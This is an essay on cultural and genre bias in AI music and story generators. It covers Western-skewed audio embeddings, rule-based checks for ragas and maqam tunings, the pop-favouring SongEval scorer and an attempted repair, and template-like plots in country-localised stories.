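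The embedding models have learned mostly from Western music. Mehta and colleagues counted the instrument examples used to train PANNs and found that 68% were guitar, drums or piano, while 1.35% were sitar. In *Universal Music Representations?*, Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos (2025) trained small classifiers on embeddings to recognise features such as genre and instruments. With embeddings from a music-only version of CLAP, accuracy was 80% on a Western collection and 61% on Carnatic music from South India, where guessing would score 50%. Solak and colleagues used a different version of CLAP, which may have the same weakness.

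This bias could make a generator look better or worse than it is. If an embedding misses what distinguishes a Carnatic song, real and generated ones will get similar numbers, and the measure will miss a failure. But the embedding will also give more weight to features it does capture, such as a steady drumbeat, so a generated song could look closer to pop than a Carnatic listener would find it.

Solak and colleagues chose PANNs and CLAP because earlier studies had found that these metrics agreed well with human preferences. One of those studies, *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025), came from their own group and used 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people. All the participants were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services, and they heard ten-second clips without vocals. Their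 agreement with CLAP is therefore weak evidence of how a fan of ghazals would judge a whole song.

The prompts are another weakness. They came largely from English-language biographies, and some were very short. One request to Riffusion read, in full, "Classical, opera, female vocals," which is too vague to indicate which singers the output should resemble. If artists from poorer countries have less detailed English biographies, their prompts will be vaguer and their distances larger, even if the generator can reproduce the genre well. A listener from the tradition might also word the request differently. *From Prompting to Describing* (2026), which compares how English- and Korean-speaking listeners describe generated music, argues that culture probably also shapes how people write prompts.

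But better prompts might help less than hoped. In *MADlibs*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) used five methods to write prompts, from leaving them blank to imitating the grammar of real captions, and generated 10,000 clips per method with each of three open models. Changing the model altered the music more than changing the method did. Each model had tendencies that persisted across prompts, such as recurring tempos, standard band line-ups or a failure to produce silences. The study didn't cover the commercial systems, and most of its prompts were random recombinations of words, so a knowledgeable musician could still do better.

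### Western music or plentiful music?

K-pop did well, while pub rock and opera did badly, even though pub rock comes from an English-speaking country and opera is among the most prestigious Western traditions. A simple divide between the West and everyone else therefore doesn't explain the genre results well. Solak and colleagues point instead to the supply of recordings. K-pop and southern hip hop have worldwide audiences and a lot of audio online, and pub rock presumably has much less.

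K-pop is an awkward test case, though, because it has plenty of recordings but is also close in form to American pop and hip hop, so a model trained only on American records might do fairly well at it. A style with plenty of recordings but different norms would be a better test, and the Asian results come closest to that. Southern Asia has an enormous film-music industry with a large presence on YouTube, but Suno scored worse there than in Sub-Saharan Africa under all three embedding models. Riffusion scored worst in Eastern Asia under two of the three, despite the large music industries of Japan, South Korea and China.

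The amount of online audio explains the genre results better than a Western/non-Western divide does, but it doesn't fully explain the regional results. Those also depend on which audio the companies actually collected, and they may have missed music that circulates mainly on Chinese platforms or under titles in non-Latin scripts. Post-training could add to the effect if the raters preferred pop. Outsiders can't separate these causes without the companies' records. But as a rough test of whether the amount of online audio matters, they could check whether a genre's distance falls as its number of tracks in LAION-DISCO-12M rises.

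### Newer versions

Solak and colleagues tested Suno v4, Udio v1.5 Allegro, Mureka v6 and Riffusion FUZZ 0.8 in 2025, and companies have since released newer models. In the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), listeners compared Alibaba's Qwen-Music with several of these newer models. Qwen-Music won 50.3% of its comparisons with Suno V5.5 and 58.3% with Mureka V8. But the report breaks the results down into eight genres (electronic, jazz and blues, punk, R&B, rock, hip hop, pop and metal), so they don't show how well Qwen-Music handles soukous or ghazals. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (October 2026) still listed broader coverage of traditions and languages as future work.

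The training data is also changing. Suno said, as part of a settlement with Warner Music Group, that it would replace its models in 2026 with ones trained on licensed music. Udio has signed deals with Universal, Warner and Merlin, which represents independent labels. If licensed catalogues replace audio gathered from the web, how well the next generators represent a musical tradition will depend partly on whether the companies that own its recordings have signed deals. Soukous could become even scarcer in the training data if small Kinshasa labels don't sign, or more common if developers license a large catalogue of older African records.

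## Ragas and maqams: traditions with explicit rules

Experts have written down some of the rules of Hindustani music (the classical music of North India) and Arabic maqam music, as they have for classical Chinese verse. A musician can therefore ask a model for a piece in a named mode and check whether the result keeps to it. This check can show which conventions a generated piece breaks, whereas a distance between generated and real songs shows only that they differ.

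### What the rules cover

A raga is a framework for melody that sets which notes a musician may use, how to move between them, where to rest and which phrases to return to. Each note gets its meaning from its relation to a fixed tonic, which a drone usually sustains throughout, as Shikarpur, Arul and Huang explain in *The Moving Drone* (2026). A tala is a repeating cycle of beats, such as the 16-beat teental.

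Raga Yaman shows how specific these rules can be. If the tonic is C, Yaman uses the notes of C major with F sharp in place of F. The prescribed ascent starts on the B below the tonic and goes directly to D, skipping C (B–D–E–F♯–G–A–B–C), while the descent runs straight down from C to C. Theorists consider E the most important note and B the second most important. A melody could therefore use the right seven notes and still not be Yaman.

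Sukheja and Sharma (2026), in *Computational Raga Recognition*, turned such rules into measurements, using 11 recordings of Yaman totaling about six hours. Their program compares resting notes, movements between notes and recurring phrases. Yaman scored 84%, the related raga Shuddha Kalyan 64.9% and the more distant Marwa 0%. But counting notes didn't identify E and B, the two most important notes according to raga theory. The tonic and the G above it were far more common, making up 85% of the sustained notes. A note's importance also depends on where it falls in a phrase, which the program doesn't take into account.

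A maqam is a melodic mode of the Arab world, and Turkish makam is a related system. In *A Guide to the Maqam Tuning Presets for Ableton Live 12*, the maqam musician Sami Abu Shumays explains that a maqam is more than a scale. Musicians build melodies from groups of three to five notes, each with its own mood and phrases, and move between the groups in ways that listeners expect. Abu Shumays can map the usual moves, but he regards them as habits that musicians must learn one by one because no simple rule generates them.

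### Asking language models for Bengali songs

Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, tested whether language models know the rules and can compose. They gave 33 models 504 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 163 covered Hindustani theory, 143 covered composers, instruments and regional traditions, and 198 required choosing which of four melodies best continued a song.

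Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.8% of the theory questions correctly. Most open models scored between 23% and 40%, and guessing would give 25%. The continuation questions may have been easier to solve without understanding the music. Qwen2.5-32B scored 36.2% on theory but 69.3% on continuation, perhaps because the wrong options came from other songs and often had mismatched rhythms.

Nine of the stronger models then wrote melodies for lyrics by Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam, two Bengali poets whose songs draw on ragas. The models wrote in ABC notation, which represents a tune as typed letters. Kader and colleagues used 50 lyrics by each poet and five levels of prompt:

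1. The lyrics alone.
2. The lyrics with a key, time signature, theme, length and request for Indian classical instruments.
3. Similar requirements as a list, with the name of the composer whose style the melody should follow.
4. The same list with criteria for a good result, such as coherence and stylistic authenticity.
5. All of this plus a short explanation of ragas, ornaments and rhythmic cycles.

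Three judges with formal training in music theory, who knew both composers' songs, rated 180 pieces, 20 from each model. All the pieces came from level 3 prompts, because the extra detail in levels 4 and 5 hadn't improved the automatic scores. The judges recognised 95% of Gemini's pieces as South Asian classical music, but only 40% as being in the requested composer's style. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also reached 40%, and no model did better. For most models, the judges heard neither composer's style in more than half of the pieces.

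The 40% figure is rough because it represents only eight pieces out of 20, and Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The judges didn't rate any real songs in the same format, which would have shown how often they could recognise Tagore from a synthesiser playing typed notation. ABC notation can't express continuous glides or small inflections of pitch, and even the Bengali notation behind the reference scores gives only hints of them, because teachers pass them on by ear. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

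None of the five prompts named a raga or a tala. They gave a time signature instead, which sets the number of beats but not the pattern of stresses that distinguishes one tala from another. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could reproduce a composer's style, and Gemini might follow a raga's rules better if the prompt stated them.

### Why the automatic measures missed the failures

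Kader and colleagues also calculated five automatic scores for the melodies. One measured whether the notation was valid and another whether it included a repeat sign, tests that a piece in any style could pass. A third measured whether a melody kept to the permitted notes of the scale. At least one model did this in 99% or more of its melodies, but the judges didn't recognise the requested composer in any of its 20 pieces.

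The scale check could also reject correct melodies. It allowed the notes of C major plus E flat, A flat and B flat, and treated any sharp as an error, so a melody in Yaman, which needs an F sharp, would have failed.

The only score that correlated significantly with the judges' verdicts on style was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here used to compare how often each note occurs in the original song and in the generated one:

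D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of note x in the original, Q(x) is its share in the generated melody, and the sum runs over all the notes. Models with lower divergence tended to do better on style (a correlation of −0.73 across the nine models). But the formula ignores the order of the notes. One of Tagore's melodies played backwards would have a divergence of 0 from the original, the best possible score, even though every ascent and characteristic phrase would be reversed.

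### A half-flat E

Maqams also use pitches that a piano doesn't have. Musicians measure the distance between pitches in cents, with 1,200 cents to an octave and 100 between neighbouring piano keys. A note c cents above a starting frequency f has the frequency f × 2^(c/1200).

In maqam bayati on D, the next note up is a half-flat E, about 150 cents above D. In equal temperament, the standard piano tuning, the nearest notes are 100 and 200 cents above D. If D is 293.7 Hz, the half-flat E is 293.7 × 2^(150/1200), or about 320 Hz.

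| Note | Cents above D | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E flat | 100 | 311 Hz |
| Half-flat E | 150 | 320 Hz |
| E | 200 | 330 Hz |

A generator limited to piano tuning will therefore play the note about 9 Hz too high or too low, even if it follows the rest of the maqam correctly.

The figure of 150 cents is a convention. Arab keyboards generally divide the octave into 24 equal steps, but Abu Shumays notes that singers and acoustic instruments don't, and that tuning varies between countries and even between cities. Ableton lists separate mid-20th-century Egyptian and Syrian tunings for maqam Rast. The same named note can also differ in pitch from one maqam to another. In a post on a forum for oud players, *The E half-flat of Bayati vs. the E half-flat of Rast*, LudwigVan (2005) quotes the reference site Maqam World as placing the half-flat E slightly lower in bayati than in Rast.

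In three Egyptian bayati recordings from a 1932 congress in Cairo, the second note lies 145, 149 and 156 cents above the tonic, according to Scale Library's *CD04_04_bayati_Egypt*, *CD05_04_bayati_Egypt* and *CD08 03 bayati Egypt*. With D at 293.7 Hz, that is a difference of only about 2 Hz. The sixth note varies much more, from 806 to 877 cents. The usual written scale puts it at B flat, or 800 cents, which fits one recording well and the other two poorly. Some of this variation may come from passages in other maqams.

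### Describing bayati in a prompt

In *MazzikaAI*, Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues (2026) tried to get the half-flat E through prompts, without retraining the model. Their system tracks what a keyboard player is doing and keeps rewriting the prompt for Lyria RealTime, a Google model that generates accompaniment during the performance. For bayati, the prompt gives the scale, describes the half-flat second note as "the expressive soul of bayati", lists ornaments and resting notes, and includes a warning against Western major and minor.

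Du and colleagues replayed one recorded performance three times with this description and three times with a generic phrase about a Western scale, then measured the pitch of the generated melody in short slices of time. Of the slices near the second note, 59.4% fell within 25 cents of the half-flat E with the description, compared with 24.1% with the generic phrase. But when they measured the sound's energy at each pitch, they found no peak at 150 cents. With either prompt, the energy near the second note was split almost evenly among E flat, half-flat E and E. They concluded that the model bends towards the quarter tone but doesn't hold it as a stable note.

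The two percentages make the effect look larger than it was. They come from 650 frames with the description and 1,530 without it, or about 386 and 369 frames on the half-flat E. The melody landed on that note about as often either way, and the description mainly reduced the time spent on the pitches around it. The results also varied between runs. With the description, D was the strongest note in two of the three runs but the sixth strongest in the other.

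The test may have been harder than a real bayati performance, though. The replayed recording was a blues session on an ordinary keyboard, which has no half-flat E, and the system sometimes makes the generator echo the player's notes.

Prohibitions may be especially hard to convey in a prompt. When Du and colleagues told the generator to silence certain instruments, a sound classifier detected one of them, the cello, more often than without the instruction. A prompt that rules out a raga's forbidden notes might fail in the same way, though they didn't separately test the warning against major and minor.

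### "Music for All"

Developers can also train a generator on more music from the tradition. In *Music for All*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tried this for Hindustani music and Turkish makam, which are scarce in the usual training data. They added small trainable modules called adapters to two open generators, MusicGen and Mustango, and kept the original parameters fixed. The adapters were 0.1% of the generators' size. They trained the adapters on nearly 18 hours of Hindustani music and more than 97 hours of Turkish makam.

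People familiar with the traditions judged the results on recall, analysis and creativity. According to MBZUAI, the adapter improved Mustango's Hindustani music by 8% and MusicGen's Turkish music by 4%. But it made Mustango's Turkish music worse and less creative, even though the training data included about five times as much Turkish music as Hindustani. The adapted Mustango still came first on seven of eight automatic measures. The adapted models also started to get worse at Western genres, so a developer who wants one model to serve every tradition may have to accept worse results in some to improve others.

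Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025), in *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*, followed this up with larger adapters, trained on about 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of Turkish music. The captions named each recording's melodic mode and rhythmic cycle. For Hindustani music, Mustango's best Fréchet audio distance was 6.4 and MusicGen's was 10.0, so Mustango's output was closer to real recordings by this measure. But the listeners preferred MusicGen, because Mustango's notes were often misaligned or off pitch. Mehta and colleagues think Mustango scored better on distance because it used a wider range of instruments, rhythms and melodies.

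The preference for MusicGen came from two people, a music expert and an avid listener. They compared clips for clarity, pleasantness and lack of unwanted noise, but not for whether they were in the raga named in the prompt. It is also unclear how much of a raga the models could have learned. The full Hindustani collection covers 200 ragas, with roughly an hour of training music for each. The team cut the recordings into 30-second segments, while Sukheja and Sharma's recordings of Yaman average more than half an hour, so a segment shows only a small part of how a performance develops.

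### What rules leave to a trained ear

Written rules could let a program detect some mistakes in generated music, such as a piece labelled Yaman that keeps resting on F natural, or a bayati melody whose second note is always 200 cents above the tonic. Much of what makes a performance convincing is harder to write down. *Melodic and Metrical Elements of Expressiveness in Hindustani Vocal Music* (2025) examined how established singers perform two well-known compositions. The singers change the type and placement of the ornaments each time they repeat a line. These changes follow patterns shared across singers, so a model could probably learn them from recordings, but the notation doesn't show them.

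Experts also notice things that nobody thought to measure. Two expert musicians who played with MazzikaAI complained most consistently that the accompaniment kept its own tempo instead of adjusting to theirs, a problem the team's pitch analysis couldn't have revealed.

Musicians who know a rule well may also break it on purpose. In *The Moving Drone*, the Hindustani singer Nithya Shikarpur improvises over a drone that changes pitch, and uses an AI model's noisy, distorted voices to create tension. Losing the fixed tonic disoriented her at first, and she used each raga's characteristic phrases to orient herself. An automatic checker would count the moving drone as an error, but a trained listener could hear that she hasn't lost her place and judge whether the risk was worth taking.

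Listeners without that training may miss mistakes. *Noise2Music* (2023), which describes a Google music generator, warns that the generator's samples may sound "authentic" to people outside a musical community, because recognising the nuances takes trained ears or cultural knowledge. Even professional raters may miss such errors if nobody asks about them. In the *Qwen-Music Technical Report*, professionals compared Chinese and English songs by overall listening experience. Raters following that instruction could prefer a pleasant melody that breaks the rules of its raga to a correct one.

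## SongEval, a song-scoring model that favours pop

Aesthetic predictors exist for songs as well as pictures. Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) published 2,399 rated songs and a scoring model trained on them in *SongEval*, and the name is used for both the dataset and the model. Like LAION's predictor, the model doesn't take the prompt as input, so a song gets the same score whether the user asked for a catchy chorus or a twenty-minute drone.

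### Sixteen raters and five criteria

Yao and colleagues had ChatGPT write prompts and lyrics for nine genres, in English and Mandarin, and gave them to five generators, including Suno, Udio and Mureka. They added a few real songs and some deliberately bad examples. Four raters listened to each song in full and scored it from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- **Coherence:** smooth transitions and a unified emotional tone.
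- **Memorability:** a melody, rhythm or lyrical hook that sticks after one listen.
- **Naturalness:** breathing and phrasing that suit the words and the rhythm.
- **Clarity of structure:** recognisable sections, such as verse, chorus and bridge.
- **Musicality:** overall enjoyment.

Unusual structures can score well if their sections are clear, but the criteria fit a good pop song better than a Hindustani performance, which may develop one raga slowly for half an hour and isn't meant to be memorable after one listen. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, also found that every pair of the five scores correlates above 0.95, so a song without a hook is likely to score badly on everything else too.

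Yao and colleagues describe their 16 raters as formally trained musicians, though according to their appendix, the outside company that managed the work also accepted "relevant auditory experience". The paper doesn't give the raters' nationalities or the kinds of music they had studied. Its stated aim is to approximate the consensus of expert musicians rather than anyone's personal taste, but experts can start from different criteria. *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), for example, uses ratings from four music experts, who scored 1,569 Chinese songs overall and on singing, melody, arrangement and audio quality, but didn't score structure separately.

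### Filtering, ranking and tuning

Developers can use SongEval's scores to filter training songs and rank generators, much as they use image scores. Other scoring models can also learn one group's judgements from SongEval's ratings. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026), a contest for song-scoring models, gave entrants those ratings as training data and SongEval's model as the baseline.

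Developers can also use scores to tune a generator. Kim and colleagues generated 900 clips, scored them with their own model, TuneJury, and trained the generator further on the 90 highest-scoring ones. At the fastest learning rate they tried, the average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, but the output also moved further from a collection of real recordings. When they repeated the process for three rounds at the slowest rate, the average score ended lower than it started. If a generator were tuned this way with SongEval, and the songs SongEval ranked highest were mostly pop, the generator would learn to make more pop.

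### What the training songs sound like

Zhang and colleagues checked whether SongEval scores some genres higher than others, starting with the songs it was trained on. The table gives their song count for each genre, the count in Yao and colleagues' paper, and the average rating.

| Genre | Songs in the 2026 count | Songs in the original count | Average rating (2026 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 1,131 | 459 | 3.50 |
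| Country | 106 | 155 | 3.43 |
| World | 16 | 228 | 3.23 |
| Rock | 253 | 324 | 3.17 |
| Electronic | 106 | 249 | 3.03 |
| Hip-hop | 287 | 145 | 2.90 |
| Blues | 70 | 195 | 2.80 |
| Classical | 262 | 105 | 2.73 |
| Other | 101 | 406 | 2.65 |
| Jazz | 67 | 133 | 2.44 |

The two counts cover the same 2,399 songs but differ widely. The original labels probably record the genre each prompt specified. Zhang and colleagues don't say where their labels came from. If those labels describe how the songs sound, then many songs prompted as world music or blues came out as pop, which would match the tendency towards pop and rock that Solak and colleagues found in commercial generators. The raters would then have heard almost no world music, however many prompts specified it. The other possibility is that the newer labels overstate the number of pop songs.

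Zhang and colleagues say that common, mainstream genres tend to get higher ratings, but ratings only loosely follow how common a genre is. Country has the second-highest average with only 106 songs, while hip-hop, the second most common genre, scores well below it. Nearly all the songs were AI-generated, so the low ratings for jazz may reflect bad jazz from the generators rather than raters' dislike of the genre. The ratings become harmful if the model learns that sounding like jazz predicts a low score and then gives good jazz low scores. Zhang and colleagues call this shortcut learning.

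### Real recordings and pairs of clips

Zhang and colleagues tested for the shortcut by running SongEval on real recordings, using 50 tracks from each of ten genres in one collection and 100 from each of ten in another. In the first collection, pop averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5, much as in the training ratings. A developer who kept only tracks scoring above 3 would keep the average pop track and discard the average jazz one. The team also trained a small classifier to tell pop from everything else. SongEval tended to give higher scores to tracks that the classifier rated as more pop-like, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 in the two collections.

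Singing could explain part of this. Yao and colleagues removed generated songs without a proper sung vocal, and one of their five criteria is about breathing. A simple measure of vocal range also correlated at 0.70 with the human ratings, averaged over the criteria. Jazz and classical recordings are often instrumental, so they may lose points for having no singing. A classifier trained to recognise pop may also partly be detecting vocals. Comparing only sung tracks would test this.

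Tracks from different genres may differ in quality even when each genre has the same number, so the most direct evidence comes from comparing SongEval's preferences with people's. Zhang and colleagues did this on CMI-Pref, a set of paired clips. They don't report the number of pairs for each combination of genres, but the last column gives the minimum implied by the percentages.

| Genres compared | People chose the first | SongEval chose the first | Repaired model chose the first | Fewest pairs that fit |
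|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop and jazz | 46.2% | 61.5% | 46.2% | 13 |
| Pop and rock | 64.5% | 77.4% | 80.6% | 31 |
| Pop and classical | 67.5% | 80.7% | 84.3% | 83 |
| Pop and hip-hop | 83.2% | 82.4% | 79.8% | 119 |
| Rock and hip-hop | 89.3% | 64.3% | 67.9% | 28 |
| Jazz and classical | 60.0% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 55 |

SongEval chose pop over jazz about 15 percentage points too often, but there may have been as few as 13 pairs, in which case it chose pop in 8 instead of 6. There is better evidence that it chose pop over classical music too often. If the minimum of 83 pairs is right, it chose pop in 67 instead of 56. It didn't choose pop over hip-hop too often, and the largest error in the table is between rock and hip-hop. So SongEval probably favours pop over classical music, and perhaps over jazz and rock, but a general preference for pop doesn't explain all its mistakes.

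Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap on a companion set, CMI-Pref-Pseudo, where SongEval scored pop above jazz in 79.5% of pairs and the recorded answers favoured pop in only 24.9%. But those answers came from a language model, Qwen3-Omni, rather than people. Qwen3-Omni picked rock over pop three times out of four, while people usually picked pop. The gap is therefore a difference between two models' judgements, either of which could be wrong.

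### The repair

Zhang and colleagues then retrained SongEval with two changes. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error between the predicted and actual ratings. The first change cubes each song's squared error before averaging, so a song with twice the squared error counts eight times as much instead of twice. This gives more weight to the songs whose ratings the model predicts badly. The second change tracks accuracy for each genre during training and adds a penalty when a genre's accuracy departs from the overall average.

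Accuracy on CMI-Pref rose from 68.7% to 71.5%. The gain was modest, but there was little room for a large one, since people who re-rated 500 of the pairs agreed with the original answers only 75.2% of the time. The correlation with pop-likeness fell from 0.88 to 0.68 in one collection and from 0.81 to 0.62 in the other.

It is less clear that the repair made the model fairer to other genres. Accuracy improved more on pairs of songs from the same genre (3.4 points), where a preference for pop can't affect the result, than on pairs from different genres (2.2 points). The model's excess preference for pop over jazz disappeared, but its excess preference for pop over rock and classical music grew.

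The penalty also treats the ratings as correct. It applies when the model predicts jazz ratings less accurately than pop ratings, not when it gives jazz lower scores. A model that reproduced every rating perfectly would receive no penalty, but it would still give the training set's jazz an average of 2.44 and its pop 3.50. If the raters were unfair to a genre, the model would learn to score it just as unfairly.

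### One quality scale for every genre

Zhang and colleagues derive their method from an assumption about ideal ratings:

p(rating | quality, genre, everything else) = p(rating | quality)

The assumption is that two songs of equal quality should get the same rating, whatever their genre. "Quality" stands for whichever musical features matter to merit, which the paper doesn't list. The assumption is hard to dispute if quality can mean "good by the standards of its own genre". But the model is meant to learn features of musicality that are the same in every genre, which requires one set of criteria for all of them.

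Suppose only two features matter, the hook and the improvisation, each scored from 1 to 5. Pop listeners give the hook 80% of the weight and jazz listeners give it 20%. One jazz recording has a great hook and dull improvisation (5 and 1), and another has a dull hook and great improvisation (1 and 5). Jazz listeners would rate them 1.8 and 4.2.

A model that ignores genre could be trained on 1,131 pop songs and 67 jazz songs, with each genre rated by its own listeners. If the two features vary in the same way in both genres, the model would put about 77% of the weight on the hook. It would score the two jazz recordings 4.1 and 1.9, close to the reverse of jazz listeners' ratings. If it were trained on equal numbers of pop and jazz songs, it would score both recordings 3.0. To rank them correctly, it would have to take genre into account.

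If criteria differ in this way, using genre to score songs isn't necessarily a shortcut, since genre indicates which criteria apply. A developer could then train the scorer on ratings from people who know each genre, and filter by keeping the best tenth of the jazz and the best tenth of the pop instead of everything above one cut-off. Someone would have to decide where genres begin and end, which is awkward for fusion. There would also be no common score for comparing a jazz record with a pop song, and philosophers dispute whether such a comparison has a right answer.

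When a study asks people to choose between clips from different genres, their choices may reflect which genre they like. Zhang and colleagues treat those choices as the truth, which assumes that genre preference doesn't influence them. But when people choose pop over hip-hop 83% of the time, the pop clips may be better made, or the raters may just prefer pop.

There is some evidence that judgements of merit depend on what a piece is meant to be. In *CMI-RewardBench*, the paper that introduced CMI-Pref, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind HPSv3) trained two models to predict which of two clips people would choose as more musical. One model received only the audio, and the other also received the request. Adding the request raised accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%. Most of the gain came from requests that included a reference recording, while a written description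 alone added only 1.6 points, or two pairs out of 125. The researchers suggest that a listener who knows the request was for "lo-fi" may hear rough sound as deliberate rather than a flaw, but the model could also be using the request to spot faults that are hard to detect from the audio.

### Whose ears the other datasets record

Other music scorers learn from different people, who worked to different instructions.

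| Dataset | Raters | Size | Idea of merit in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval | 16, described as musically trained | 2,399 songs | Hooks, clear sections, natural singing |
| CMI-Pref | 31, described as experts | 4,027 pairs | "Finished, natural, and professional" |
| MusicPrefs | Crowdworkers, nine of them in the pilot | 2,520 pairs | "Conventionally musical" |
| TuneJury's pool | Three groups of non-experts and SongEval's raters | About 17,500 training pairs | Varies by source |

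Ma and colleagues gave CMI-Pref's raters a glossary that lists "catchy" and "memorable" as good qualities in a melody, and "repetitive" and "wandering" as bad ones. Techno depends on repetition, and the slow, unmetered opening of a raga might well strike an outsider as wandering. The raters listened to each clip for a median of 13.5 seconds, which can be less than one rhythmic cycle in a slow Hindustani performance. To protect the raters' privacy, the team kept little information about them, so others can't check which musical traditions the raters knew.

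The scorer trained on CMI-Pref tends to give classical, jazz and pop higher scores than electronic and experimental music, while SongEval puts jazz and classical near the bottom. The raters, instructions and songs all differed, so it's unclear which caused the disagreement, but one scorer could filter out a jazz musician's work and the other could favour it.

MusicPrefs favours conventional music most openly. Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.40 for each pair of instrumental clips they compared. The instructions include the question "How conventionally musical is the recording?" and describe music that sounds abstract, noisy or chaotic as bad. A free-jazz recording could lose under these instructions even if the rater loved it. For the pilot, the team recruited nine people from an online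 group for such workers, and each of the nine supplied between 3% and 16% of the preferences. The paper also proposes an automatic measure of how far generated music is from real music, using 4,230 popular pop clips as the default reference.

Young English speakers recruited by Grötschla and colleagues supplied 71% of TuneJury's training pairs. The rest come from MusicPrefs, SongEval and a public voting website. Pooling sources makes TuneJury less dependent on any one group, but it can also pass on a source's bias. To turn SongEval's ratings into pairs, Kim and colleagues matched songs at random and kept the pairs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. Pop averages about one point higher than jazz, so when a pop song is matched with a jazz song, the pair will often be kept, with pop as the winner.

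## Stories and pictures made for a named country

A user who doesn't want the default can name a country, as in "a Norwegian story" or "a birthday party in Uganda". This takes no special knowledge, and it could change what the work contains, how it presents that content, or both. In stories, naming a country reliably changes the characters' names, the food and the scenery, but often not the plot. In pictures, people from the country often find that even the scenery is wrong.

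### Changing the props or changing the story

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adapting a story to a country, illustrating them with a children's story about honesty. In templated localisation, the writer keeps one plot and changes details such as names, food and places. Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice, and each goes back to return the extra change he was given by mistake. In holistic localisation, the country also shapes the events. Mark still returns the change, but Biren now drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai. Tired and almost home, he finds a bag that his last passenger left behind and turns round to return it.

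Templates that change only the local details suit some jobs, such as adapting an existing picture book for a new market. But changing those details can't turn a story built on a conflict into *kishōtenketsu*, a narrative structure that often has no conflict.

To see which kind of localisation models use, Bhatt and colleagues asked five of them for children's stories in English on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for 193 nationalities. With five attempts at each prompt, this produced 120,625 stories per model. They then scored how strongly each word was associated with each nationality:

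association(w, c) = log[P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] / −log P(w, c)

Here P(w) is how common the word is, P(c) is how common the nationality is, and P(w, c) is how often the two occur together. The score is 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they only occur together.

Next, they trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story. On GPT-4o mini's stories it scored 0.968 out of 1, while random guessing would score 0.005. They then masked each nationality's most strongly associated words, a few more at a time, until the classifier did no better than guessing. For GPT-4o mini, this required masking 11% of the vocabulary. Masking the same number of random words lowered the score less.

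If the plots differed from country to country, the text left after masking should have differed too. To test this, Bhatt and colleagues compared pairs of stories on the same topic and measured what share of the four-word sequences in either story appeared in both. They treated every masked word as the same blank, so "a boy named Timmy" matched "a boy named Arjun".

| Model | Vocabulary masked | Shared sequences across nationalities, before → after masking | After masking, as a share of the figure within one nationality |
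|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 3.0% → 3.8% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.6% → 2.1% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.2% → 2.8% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.8% → 1.3% | 71% |

The last column is the best evidence for a common template. Once the marked words are removed, a Brazilian and a Japanese story share nearly as many phrases as two Brazilian stories. The phrase "There lived a young boy named", followed by a blank, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "became a role model" appeared in stories for 192. The hero's school was often an academy with a local-sounding name, such as "Hanbok", the word for traditional Korean dress, in stories for South Korea.

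But two GPT-4o mini stories share only about 2% of their four-word sequences, so they are much less alike than the two versions of the sandwich story. The GPT-4o mini stories may still have the same plot in different words, which a count of shared phrases can't detect.

The range of 9% to 17% is a share of the distinct words in all the stories pooled together. Many of those words never appear in a given country's stories, so the masked words could include a good part of the vocabulary that one country's stories use. Some of the masked words could also belong to the plot. If Indian stories really were more often about rickshaw drivers, "rickshaw" and "passenger" would be among the first words masked. The study shows that a limited list of words accounts for the difference between nationalities, but it is weaker evidence that all those words are props.

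Bhatt and colleagues also compared the marked words with a published list of national stereotypes. Of the 61 countries with a match, 19 had stereotypes that raters found offensive on average, and most of these were in Africa and West Asia. The evidence for individual countries is thin. Tunisia and Syria had the highest averages for GPT-4o mini, at 3.667 on a scale that goes up to 5. The ten highest averages are all multiples of one third, as they would be if three raters had graded a single matching word for each country.

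All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and each received one short prompt for a children's story. A newer model, or a prompt that describes the setting in detail, might produce more varied plots.

### A festival saves the town

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, studied plots more directly by reading stories as well as counting words. In January 2025 they asked GPT-4o mini 50 times to "write a 1500 word potential American story", and did the same for 235 other countries and territories, for a total of 11,800 stories.

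In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her small hometown. She learns that people are moving away, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers its spirit, and she decides to stay. Of the 50 American stories, 23 had titles beginning "The Last Train".

The Norwegian stories add a fjord and a forest spirit, who warns the heroine that nature and the village are out of balance. She usually restores the balance by rallying the villagers. Of the 50 stories, 20 are called "The Whispering Pines". In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the traditions, and the protagonist revives them by organising a festival. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and the villagers respond with murals, vigils and storytelling until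 a peace agreement lets them go home.

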